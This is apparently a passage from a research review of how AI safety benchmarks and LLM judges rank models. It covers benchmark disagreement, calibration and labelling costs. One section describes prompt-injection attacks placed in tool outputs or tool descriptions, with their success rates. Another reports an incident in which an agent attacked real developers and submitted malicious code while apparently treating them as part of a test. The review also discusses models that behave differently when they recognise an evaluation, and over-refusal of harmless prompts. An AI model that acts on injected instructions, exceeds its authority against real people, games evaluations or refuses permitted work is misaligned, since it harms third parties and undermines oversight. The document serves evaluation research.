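*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 18 models on InjecAgent and on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when a user asks for it. In 90 of the 153 pairs of models, one model is safer on InjecAgent and the other is safer on AgentHarm. Some of those differences are too small to trust, but a tester who took the scores at face value could order only the other 63 pairs without deciding how much weight to give each test.

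### Whether safety benchmarks agree

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. One way to check is whether tests of the same concept rank models similarly and tests of different concepts agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

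Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were close to zero or negative. A buyer who compares models on two benchmarks meant to measure bias may therefore get unrelated rankings.

Desai and colleagues found that the way benchmarks were scored predicted their agreement with each other better than their subject did. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks they analysed, those scored by a language model judge resembled each other even when they covered different concepts. Once they accounted for whether a benchmark used such a judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. This might be because judges make similar errors on different benchmarks, but judges also tend to score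 free-form answers, which require different skills from multiple-choice questions.

Some safety benchmarks partly measure ability. BBQ, a widely used test of bias, describes a situation and asks a question that the description does not answer. For example, it says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks.

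But better reasoning does not improve every safety score. Desai and colleagues found that scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to get worse as models became more capable. A more capable model is therefore likely to rank higher on some safety scores and lower on others.

The clearest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks usually did badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model refuses acceptable requests. Among ten models trained by different AI agents in *RSI Arena* (2026), the one with the lowest risk on the safety benchmark FORTRESS refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct, a comparison model. Whether it is the safest depends on whether unnecessary refusals count as safety failures, as they probably should for a model that gives first-aid advice.

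The comparison reverses on other measures in the same study. Three of the ten models refused only 54% to 64% of harmful requests, while NVIDIA Instruct refused 99%. But nine of the ten were more honest than NVIDIA Instruct on the MASK benchmark, so at least two of those three were more honest than it and also more willing to help with harmful requests.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such conflicts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranked 26 small models on five sets of safety tests and found that a model near the top on one set could rank much lower on another. It argues that tests of the same or similar aspects of safety are useful for decisions only if their rankings are consistent. Wang and colleagues argue that disagreement doesn't invalidate a benchmark, because a score is valid only for a particular use and the tests they studied measure different behaviours. Desai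 and colleagues also don't treat weak correlations as proof of bad design, since a concept like bias may have several parts.

The two positions are compatible if the tests in question measure different things, so the important case is a pair of tests that should agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a set of disguised harmful requests, both of which score how far a model complies with a harmful request. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. This was the strongest adjusted relationship in the study, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). The result suggests that different tests can rank models similarly on a fairly narrow property, such as willingness to help with harm.

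Rankings of a few models are poor evidence that two safety tests agree or conflict. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

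A single unusual model can also make two tests appear to agree. In Li and colleagues' results, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench put 30 of 49 untied pairs in the same order, or 61%. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on both tests, so they agree on all ten pairs that include it. Without Grok, they agree on 20 of 39 pairs, or 51%, which is about what chance would give.

The scoring rule can change the order even within one benchmark. AgentHarm's score measures how much of the harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refused, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, had the best of the 18 AgentHarm scores and almost the worst InjecAgent score. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model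 that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### The same attack by a different route

Even a single harm can produce two orderings of models. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with four sets of tasks. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that told the agent what the tool does. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success did not change.

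Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9% (95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). The other 43 pairs kept their order, so if a tester used one ordering as the reference, the other would have a pairwise ranking accuracy of 55%. Two random orderings of 13 models would agree on at least 43 pairs about one time in three.

Attacks through tool outputs succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time and against GPT-4.1 54.9% of the time. For attacks through tool descriptions, the rates were 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% for GPT-4.1. The benchmark's software determined success by checking what the agent had done, so these reversals did not come from a judge model's errors, and each ordering can be correct for its own attack route.

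Part of the 44.9% could still be noise, since some models had as few as 25 trials on a set of tasks. But the weaknesses were fairly consistent across tasks. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict which route would be more dangerous for a model on the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. The reversals appeared in all four sets, at rates from 38.5% to 57.7%. The study covers only two routes and mainly one wording of the attack, so the 44.9% figure could be quite different for other attacks.

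A tester could rank each model by the route on which it performs worse. This rule needs no weights, and it ordered only 15 of the 78 pairs differently from testing tool outputs alone. It makes sense for security, where attackers choose the route and are likely to find the weakest one, but less so for accidental harms, because users don't go looking for a model's worst behaviour.

Comparisons of defences also depend on the attack route. On a smaller set of tests, repeating the user's request to the agent cut successful attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but successful attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack by either route, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

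These results also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' main finding, that four safety benchmarks almost completely disagree on how to rank models. They report a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so their value is lower than chance would usually give. For one of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, they report a 100% attack success rate against GPT-5.4. Sakib and colleagues measured 0% for the same model when attacks came through tool outputs, the usual route. The two studies did not run identical attacks, but such a large gap suggests that Li and colleagues' AgentDojo figures may show how often models resisted attacks rather than how often attacks succeeded. If so, the strongest disagreement they report, a tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, should be an agreement of +0.53.

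### When people rank something other than safety

The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues rated medical answers for harmlessness and also chose which ones they preferred. We can therefore treat their preferences as if they were a safety judge's and calculate their pairwise ranking accuracy.

The published results cover 12 models, which make 66 pairs, or 65 without Pixtral Large and GPT-4o, which have the same harmlessness failure rate. The model that clinicians preferred has the lower harmlessness failure rate in 35 of the 65 pairs (54%) and the lower factual accuracy failure rate in 36 of 65. Preference therefore orders these models little better than chance on either measure.

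GPT-OSS-120B has a large effect on the result. It was the clinicians' favourite but had the highest harmlessness failure rate, so all 11 of its pairs count as errors. Without it, ranking by preference would order 35 of 54 pairs correctly, or 65%.

A chart in the paper shows correlations of −0.61 and −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, which would mean a fairly strong relationship, but recalculating them from the paper's table gives about −0.06 for both. A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference. The recalculated values fit the 54% much better and still support the paper's main claim that preference is a poor guide to safety.

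These results don't rank the models by safety, because the models answered different cases, and the choice of cases can greatly change a failure rate. Clinicians failed 24.4% of answers about heart tracings on harmlessness, but only 1.4% of answers about reproductive health. If two identical models had those failure rates, and one answered only questions about reproductive health while the other answered equal numbers of both, their overall rates would be 1.4% and 12.9%. Models that could read images were in fact more likely to get the difficult image-based cases.

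Comparing two answers to the same case avoids this problem, and preference then looks like a better guide to safety. In 5,162 such comparisons, clinicians rated their preferred answer as more harmless 54% of the time, equally harmless 42% of the time and less harmless 4% of the time. A good overall impression of an answer may have raised both its harmlessness rating and the clinician's preference for it. The ties are a larger problem, because qualities such as clarity or completeness can decide the vote when both answers are equally harmless.

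### When a model recognises the test

All the rankings so far describe how models behaved during tests. A model that detects a test may behave differently in real use, and models differ in how often they detect tests.

Suppose two models never do anything harmful when they recognise a test. The first recognises 80% of tests and acts harmfully in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. The second recognises 20% of tests and acts harmfully in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Their measured rates of harm are 2% and 4%, so the first model looks safer. If both treat deployment as real, their rates there will be 10% and 5%. A judge that labelled every test response correctly would still rank the models in the wrong order, and human labellers would agree with it, because the responses would contain no sign of the problem. If all models recognised tests equally often, their rates would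 shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same, as it does when a judge misses the same share of every model's harms.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is only a test. For a routine evaluation of cyber abilities in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of them, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project.

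That agent had reasoned that GitHub, the website where programmers share code, was "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic investigated and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task.

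*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes AISI's replay of the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought no real person would suffer, unless it did not believe what AISI told it.

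The replays also included newer Claude models, which attacked less than Mythos 5 and would rank as safer on that result alone. They also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain why they attacked less. Comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not would help separate the two explanations, though a model can suspect a test without saying so.

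Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that models could not reliably distinguish from a real deployment, but still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. For ranking, it matters whether some models recognise the test much more often than others. A tester can estimate this by asking each model, after a sample of runs, whether the situation was real. The answers are only a rough guide, because the question itself may make a model more likely to answer that it was a test.

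### Orderings for a stated purpose

Models have a true safety order once the tester specifies the harm she cares about, the population of requests, the possible routes of attack and the conditions of use. Each model then has a definite probability of giving a harmful response, and these probabilities rank the models, apart from exact ties, even if the ranking is hard to measure.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) makes a similar point about pairs of responses. It defines agreement as the probability that a scorer and a reference prefer the same response in a pair drawn from a stated population. Changing the population changes the quantity being measured, so a claim about agreement applies only to the population that the test set represents. By the same reasoning, if a judge orders all 15 pairs correctly on requests about weapons, that result is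 no evidence of how well it would order them on requests for medical advice.

Stating the intended use narrows the choice of weights but may not settle it. A hospital can count how many questions about drug doses its staff ask and estimate how often a wrong answer would reach a patient. It still has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer, and another hospital could reasonably choose a different number. Both hospitals could use the same test results if the tester published the rate for each harm separately, along with the weight at which the order changes. For the two models in the first example, the tester could report that Gemini is safer whenever hidden instructions get more than 41% of the weight.

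Some pairs of models can be ranked without weighting the harms. Eleven of the models that Li and colleagues tested have results for AgentHarm, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. In 36 of their 55 pairs, one model did at least as well as the other on all three and better on at least one. Claude Opus 4.6 had lower failure rates than Grok 4.20 on all three, by 68 points on AgentHarm and 55 on ODCV-Bench. No choice of weights for these three harms could put Grok ahead, although adding a fourth harm might. Grok did better than Claude on the doubtful AgentDojo figures, so a single reversed column would be enough to make the two models look impossible to rank.

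## Decisions that need more than an ordering

Once a tester has specified the harm and the conditions of use, she can identify the safest model from a correct ranking. She may also need to know whether that model is safe enough to release, how much safer it is than the next one, and how serious its failures are. Pairwise ranking accuracy doesn't measure any of these three things, so a judge with a perfect score can still lead her to a bad decision.

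### A perfect ranking that passes an unsafe model

Suppose a regulator allows a model on the market only if it gives harmful responses to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. The regulator's judge flags exactly half of every model's harmful responses and no harmless ones.

| Target model | True rate | Measured rate | Result under the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 0.6% | 0.3% | Passes |
| Juniper | 1.5% | 0.75% | Passes wrongly |
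| Larch | 2.4% | 1.2% | Fails |
| Oak | 6.0% | 3.0% | Fails |

The judge orders all six pairs correctly but passes Juniper, which would give 150,000 harmful responses to ten million dangerous requests, compared with 100,000 for a model exactly at the limit. More prompts would only make the 0.75% figure more precise, and any model with a true rate between 1% and 2% would also pass. Zhang's prompts had a similar effect with real models, producing the same order but very different rates.

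A fairly small human sample would serve the regulator better. If people read 300 random responses from Juniper, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful response. The regulator could therefore pass a model only if its sample of 300 contains no harmful responses. That rule is strict, though, because a model that gives harmful responses 0.5% of the time would fail it 78% of the time.

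The judge also halves the gaps between models. Replacing Larch with Juniper would prevent nine harmful responses per 1,000 dangerous requests, but the judge's scores would show a benefit of only 4.5, which might not seem worth a higher price. Gaps between real models can vary far more than this without changing the order. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored higher for safety than Gemma 3 of the same size in both Norwegian (23 to 17 out of 100) and English (68 to 8). The scenarios differed between the languages, and the judge was a Qwen model, so some of the gap may come from the test.

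A ranking by harmful-response rate gives an insult the same weight as working instructions for a nerve agent. If all of Juniper's failures were insults and all of Hazel's were weapon instructions, most people would prefer Juniper, even though it fails more often.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

A buyer who needs one model cares mostly about the top of the ranking. She can score a judge by its top-choice accuracy, which is how often the model it ranks first is actually the safest. She can also use simple regret, which *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses to measure the gap in performance between the best available model and the chosen one. For safety, simple regret is the chosen model's true harmful-response rate minus the lowest true rate in the group.

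The table shows both measures for the first invented example, with the human labels (Ash 6%, Cedar 11%, Birch 15%, Dogwood 33%) taken as the truth.

| Judge's order, safest first | Pairs correct | Chooses the safest model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 5 of 6 | Yes | 0 points |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch, Dogwood | 5 of 6 | No | 5 points |
| Ash, Dogwood, Birch, Cedar | 3 of 6 | Yes | 0 points |

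The first two judges have the same pairwise ranking accuracy, but only the second makes the buyer lose points. The third orders pairs no better than chance but still picks the right model. If Ash became unavailable, however, the third judge would lead the buyer to choose Dogwood and lose 22 points.

Kwon and colleagues found a real case of this among methods for choosing image classification models. On one task, one method did better than a rival on both of the usual ranking measures for the top five models, but the rival picked the best model.

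Expected loss is the average loss over many repeats of the test, and it doesn't always fall when top-choice accuracy rises. If the two safest models have rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, a judge that picks the wrong one half the time has an expected loss of 0.1 percentage points. If the rates are 5% and 20%, a judge that picks the wrong one 5% of the time has an expected loss of 0.75 percentage points.

Testers can also measure how much a judge's choices improve on random ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) did this for a judge that chose one of four responses to each prompt. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing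 between responses to the same prompt. A random choice among the four models would average 16.25%, so by this measure the judge that picked Cedar achieves 51% of the possible improvement.

For a limit like the regulator's, the tester should measure calibration error, the average absolute difference between the judge's rates and the true ones. In the first invented example, the strict judge orders every pair correctly but has a calibration error of 20 points, while the lenient judge gets one pair wrong and has an error of 3 points. Under a 10% limit, the strict judge would reject all four models, including Ash, and the lenient judge would wrongly pass Birch. Because even a judge with a low average error can make such mistakes, the tester should also check how often the judge is wrong about models near the limit, and in which direction.

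| Decision | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| Publish a full ranking, or drop the worst few models | Pairwise ranking accuracy |
| Choose one model | Top-choice accuracy, or expected loss if the gaps vary |
| Apply a limit, or estimate the total harm | Calibration error, especially near the limit |
| Screen for severe failures | Critical-miss rate |

The critical-miss rate is the share of severe failures that a judge grades as minor or as a pass. It is central to how Gautam and colleagues choose a judge.

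### Comparing models without labelled data

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit for buyers who have no labelled safety test in their own language, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run on its own computers. One model, the auditor, plays the user in a fixed set of scenarios. The target model replies over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation. SimpleAudit reports the average score out of 100 and the critical rate, the share of conversations with the worst grade.

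Without labels, nobody can check whether the grades are accurate. Gautam and colleagues instead ask whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, whether they depend mainly on the target model, and whether they stay the same when the test is repeated. They use eight Norwegian scenarios and versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters.

To test a known difference, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, which lack the internal feature that makes the model refuse. They ran each version ten times and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores above a random run of its altered copy, where 0.5 is chance. With the two larger models as judge and auditor, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for all three sizes of target model. They excluded the two smaller judges from this range because those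 judges missed too many severe failures. The gap between the ordinary and altered models is also wide, so a judge with serious faults can pass this kind of test.

They used partial η² to see what affects the scores. This is the variation that one factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values need not add up to 1 across factors.

| Factor | Ordinary and altered models | Ordinary models only |
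|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The target model matters most in both columns. But among ordinary models, which are what a buyer usually compares, the choice of auditor matters nearly as much, and the intervals overlap slightly. Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges matter less than these figures suggest, because a judge that is harsh on every model lowers all the scores and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. They do not measure how much of the variation cancels. Changing the auditor does alter the gaps. When GPT-5 was the auditor, playing the user, it drew failures from every ordinary model, and the differences between them almost disappeared.

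Gautam and colleagues tested repeatability by comparing averages of fewer runs with the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, which they take as evidence that ten runs give a stable score. This evidence is weak because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run shifts the average by a ninth of the difference between that run and the ten-run average, so a typical difference of 8.3 points with one run would fall to 0.9 with nine however noisy the scores were.

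The spread between runs is a better guide. In the procurement case that Gautam and colleagues also report, the largest Borealis model averaged 43.7 (standard deviation 5.0 points) and the largest Gemma model averaged 37.6 (standard deviation 4.9). With ten runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 10 points. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect this gap on these scenarios, but not a gap of one or two points.

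A score can depend mainly on the target model and still not measure safety. Gautam and colleagues ran the same tests on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic with 38 default scores. Its score for "concerning" behaviour passed every test. Its score for unprompted bizarre behaviour also varied mostly with the target model, but it separated ordinary from altered models with AUROCs of only 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 at the three sizes. This second score seems to have reflected differences in ability.

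### Choosing a judge by the failures it misses

Testers often choose a judge by how well its ranking correlates with that of a stronger judge. Gautam and colleagues call this the wrong measure for a public body, because a judge can rank the models correctly while marking severe failures as minor. Suppose one model fails critically in 20% of conversations and another in 10%, and the judge downgrades 44% of each model's critical failures. It will report critical failure rates of 11.2% and 5.6%, which are too low but in the right order.

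Gautam and colleagues took the conversations that GPT-5 graded as severe failures and calculated what share of them each local judge graded as low in severity or as a pass. The share was 44% for the 4-billion-parameter judge, about 10% for each of the judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% for GPT-5 when it graded the same conversations again. Gautam and colleagues consider the two larger local judges good enough for use by public bodies.

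These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, so the judges' true miss rates remain unknown. The calculation omits severe failures that GPT-5 overlooks, and it penalises a local judge for correctly grading a conversation that GPT-5 wrongly calls severe. Suppose there are 100 truly severe failures, GPT-5 recognises 80 of them, and a local judge misses 10% of those 80. Its true miss rate could be from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the other 20 it catches. The comparison is good evidence against the smallest judge, unless GPT-5 is badly wrong about what counts as severe. It is weaker evidence that the larger judges are safe to rely on. Gautam and colleagues list calibration against human judgement as future work.

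### When the safer model depends on the measure

The procurement case compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two families of models that an agency could run locally, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model was both auditor and judge. In the table, each difference is Borealis minus Gemma, in percentage points, so a positive score difference and a negative critical-rate difference both favour Borealis.

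| Model size (parameters) | Borealis score | Gemma score | Difference in critical rate | Language scenarios: score difference | Language scenarios: critical-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 3.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 13.7 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | 35.3 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | 37.6 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis is ahead overall at every size, though its lead at 1 billion parameters is within the noise. On the scenarios about language, Gemma has the better score at two sizes and fewer critical failures at three. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis has the higher average score but fails critically more often. A good average can hide a few critical failures. For example, two critical failures and eight safe conversations average 80, while ten conversations with the second-best grade average only 75.

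The language reversal could easily be chance, because the difference of 3.8 points is three conversations out of 80. Borealis's overall advantage is better supported, and in health care Borealis had both the higher score and the lower critical rate at every size.

The case also shows why a buyer needs the models' absolute scores as well as their ranking. The largest Borealis model ranked first, but the judge passed it in only 21.7% of conversations and found a critical failure in 15.3%. An agency could reasonably decide to buy none of these models. Gautam and colleagues present the results as evidence for experts to review and do not recommend a purchase.

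### Correcting a judge's rates with human labels

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, she can work backwards from its measured rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. In the error model from earlier, the measured rate is m = f + (s − f)·r, where s is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags. Solving for the true rate gives

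r = (m − f) / (s − f)

For Juniper, m is 0.75%, s is 50% and f is 0, so the corrected rate is 0.75% / 0.5 = 1.5%, which exceeds the 1% limit. The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* accounts only for false alarms, so it would leave the rate at 0.75% because this judge raises none.

In practice the tester has to estimate s and f from labels. Suppose the judge flags 75 of Juniper's 10,000 responses. On a separate labelled set, it catches 50 of 100 harmful responses and flags none of 1,000 harmless ones. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend then runs from about 0.8% to 1.9%, so the regulator still can't tell whether Juniper meets the limit. The main difficulty is uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 responses is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, which would make the corrected figure 0.9%, just under the limit.

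Labelling for this correction also takes a lot of work when harm is rare, because people would have to read about 6,700 of Juniper's responses to find 100 harmful ones. The tester could reuse labels from other models even if the share of harmful responses is different, but the formula is valid only if s and f are the same in both sets, and these rates can differ between models.

Reusing them also cannot correct a wrong ranking. With the same s and f for every model, the correction subtracts the same number from each measured rate and divides by the same number, so the order stays the same as long as s exceeds f. If the original order is wrong, the correction can make the mistake look larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with answers to biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

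| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted correction from each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula's denominator is close to zero and the interval in the third row is very wide. Only the last method gave the right direction, and it overestimated the lead. Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models before applying the same correction to them, and making a weaker claim when they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly advises calibrating every combination of judge and target model,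 because judges underestimated the accuracy of models better than themselves.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this advice into a routine test. They fit a correction on one system's labelled responses, then label a small sample from each other system to check whether the correction still holds on average. On five systems answering 4,961 prompts, with labels for 5% of the data, the corrected scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly. The correction failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose true average was 0.31 below the corrected estimate. Landesberg and Narayan would not use this correction to report a level for that system. This rule is sensible because a ranking can be correct even when the levels are wrong. GPT-5 supplied the "true" labels, so these results don't show how well the method recovers human judgements.

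Newer methods try to relax the assumption of equal errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of responses. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) estimates the score human raters would give a new model, or the difference between that score and an older model's, while allowing for each judge's biases.

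### How many labels a judge can save

A tester with a limited number of labels could use them all to measure the target model's rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction does better than this, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it must be right at least 98.6% of the time to be worth using on a model with a true rate of 1.5%, but only about 85% of the time on a model with a true rate of 50%.

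Prediction-powered inference, the method behind the prediction-powered evaluation described earlier, avoids this drawback. Suppose a judge flags 8.5% of 10,000 responses from one model. On another 400 of the model's responses, people call 15% harmful and the judge flags 9%. The judge's rate is 6 points too low on the labelled set, so adding 6 points to 8.5% gives a corrected rate of 14.5%. If the judge is poor, the tester can give its verdicts less weight. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

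Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much a judge can add. They assume that people label a random sample of the model's responses, that the judge gives as many yes-or-no verdicts as the tester likes, and that the estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, no method can make the labels worth more than

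1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without the judge. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdict accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the target model's own score. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

For safety, the target model's score is its share of safe responses, so the limit applies whenever the judge gets verdicts wrong at least as often as the model gives harmful responses. The limit therefore applies to more judges when the model is safer. For Juniper, any judge with a verdict accuracy between 50% and 98.5% can at most double the value of the labels. A judge that makes fewer errors can do better, and one that errs half as often as the model gives harmful responses can at most quadruple the labels' value. The halving judge errs exactly that often on Juniper, but by the correlation formula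 it only about doubles it.

Many judges add far less. The OpenAI Moderation classifier matched Wan and colleagues' annotator on 92% of responses, but its factor is only 1.04, so adding its verdicts would help about as much as having 4% more labels. Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern outside safety. With yes-or-no verdicts on general-knowledge questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

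This makes the judge least useful for the comparisons that need the most labels. The earlier pair of models, with rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, needed about 2,700 labelled responses each. If the factor-of-two limit applies to both models and their prompts are separate, even the best possible use of a judge would leave about 1,350 responses to label for each model.

The limit does not apply if a tester is willing to assume that the judge errs equally on every model, since she can then reuse old labels, at the risk Fiedler describes. It also may not apply to a specialised judge, which may be much more reliable than the models it assesses, particularly if recognising harm is easier than avoiding it. The limit concerns a single model's rate, and a tester who needs only a ranking can instead estimate the difference between two models. But Dorner and colleagues warn that choosing the best weights separately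 for each pair gives a model a different estimated rate in each comparison, so the results may not fit into a single ranking.
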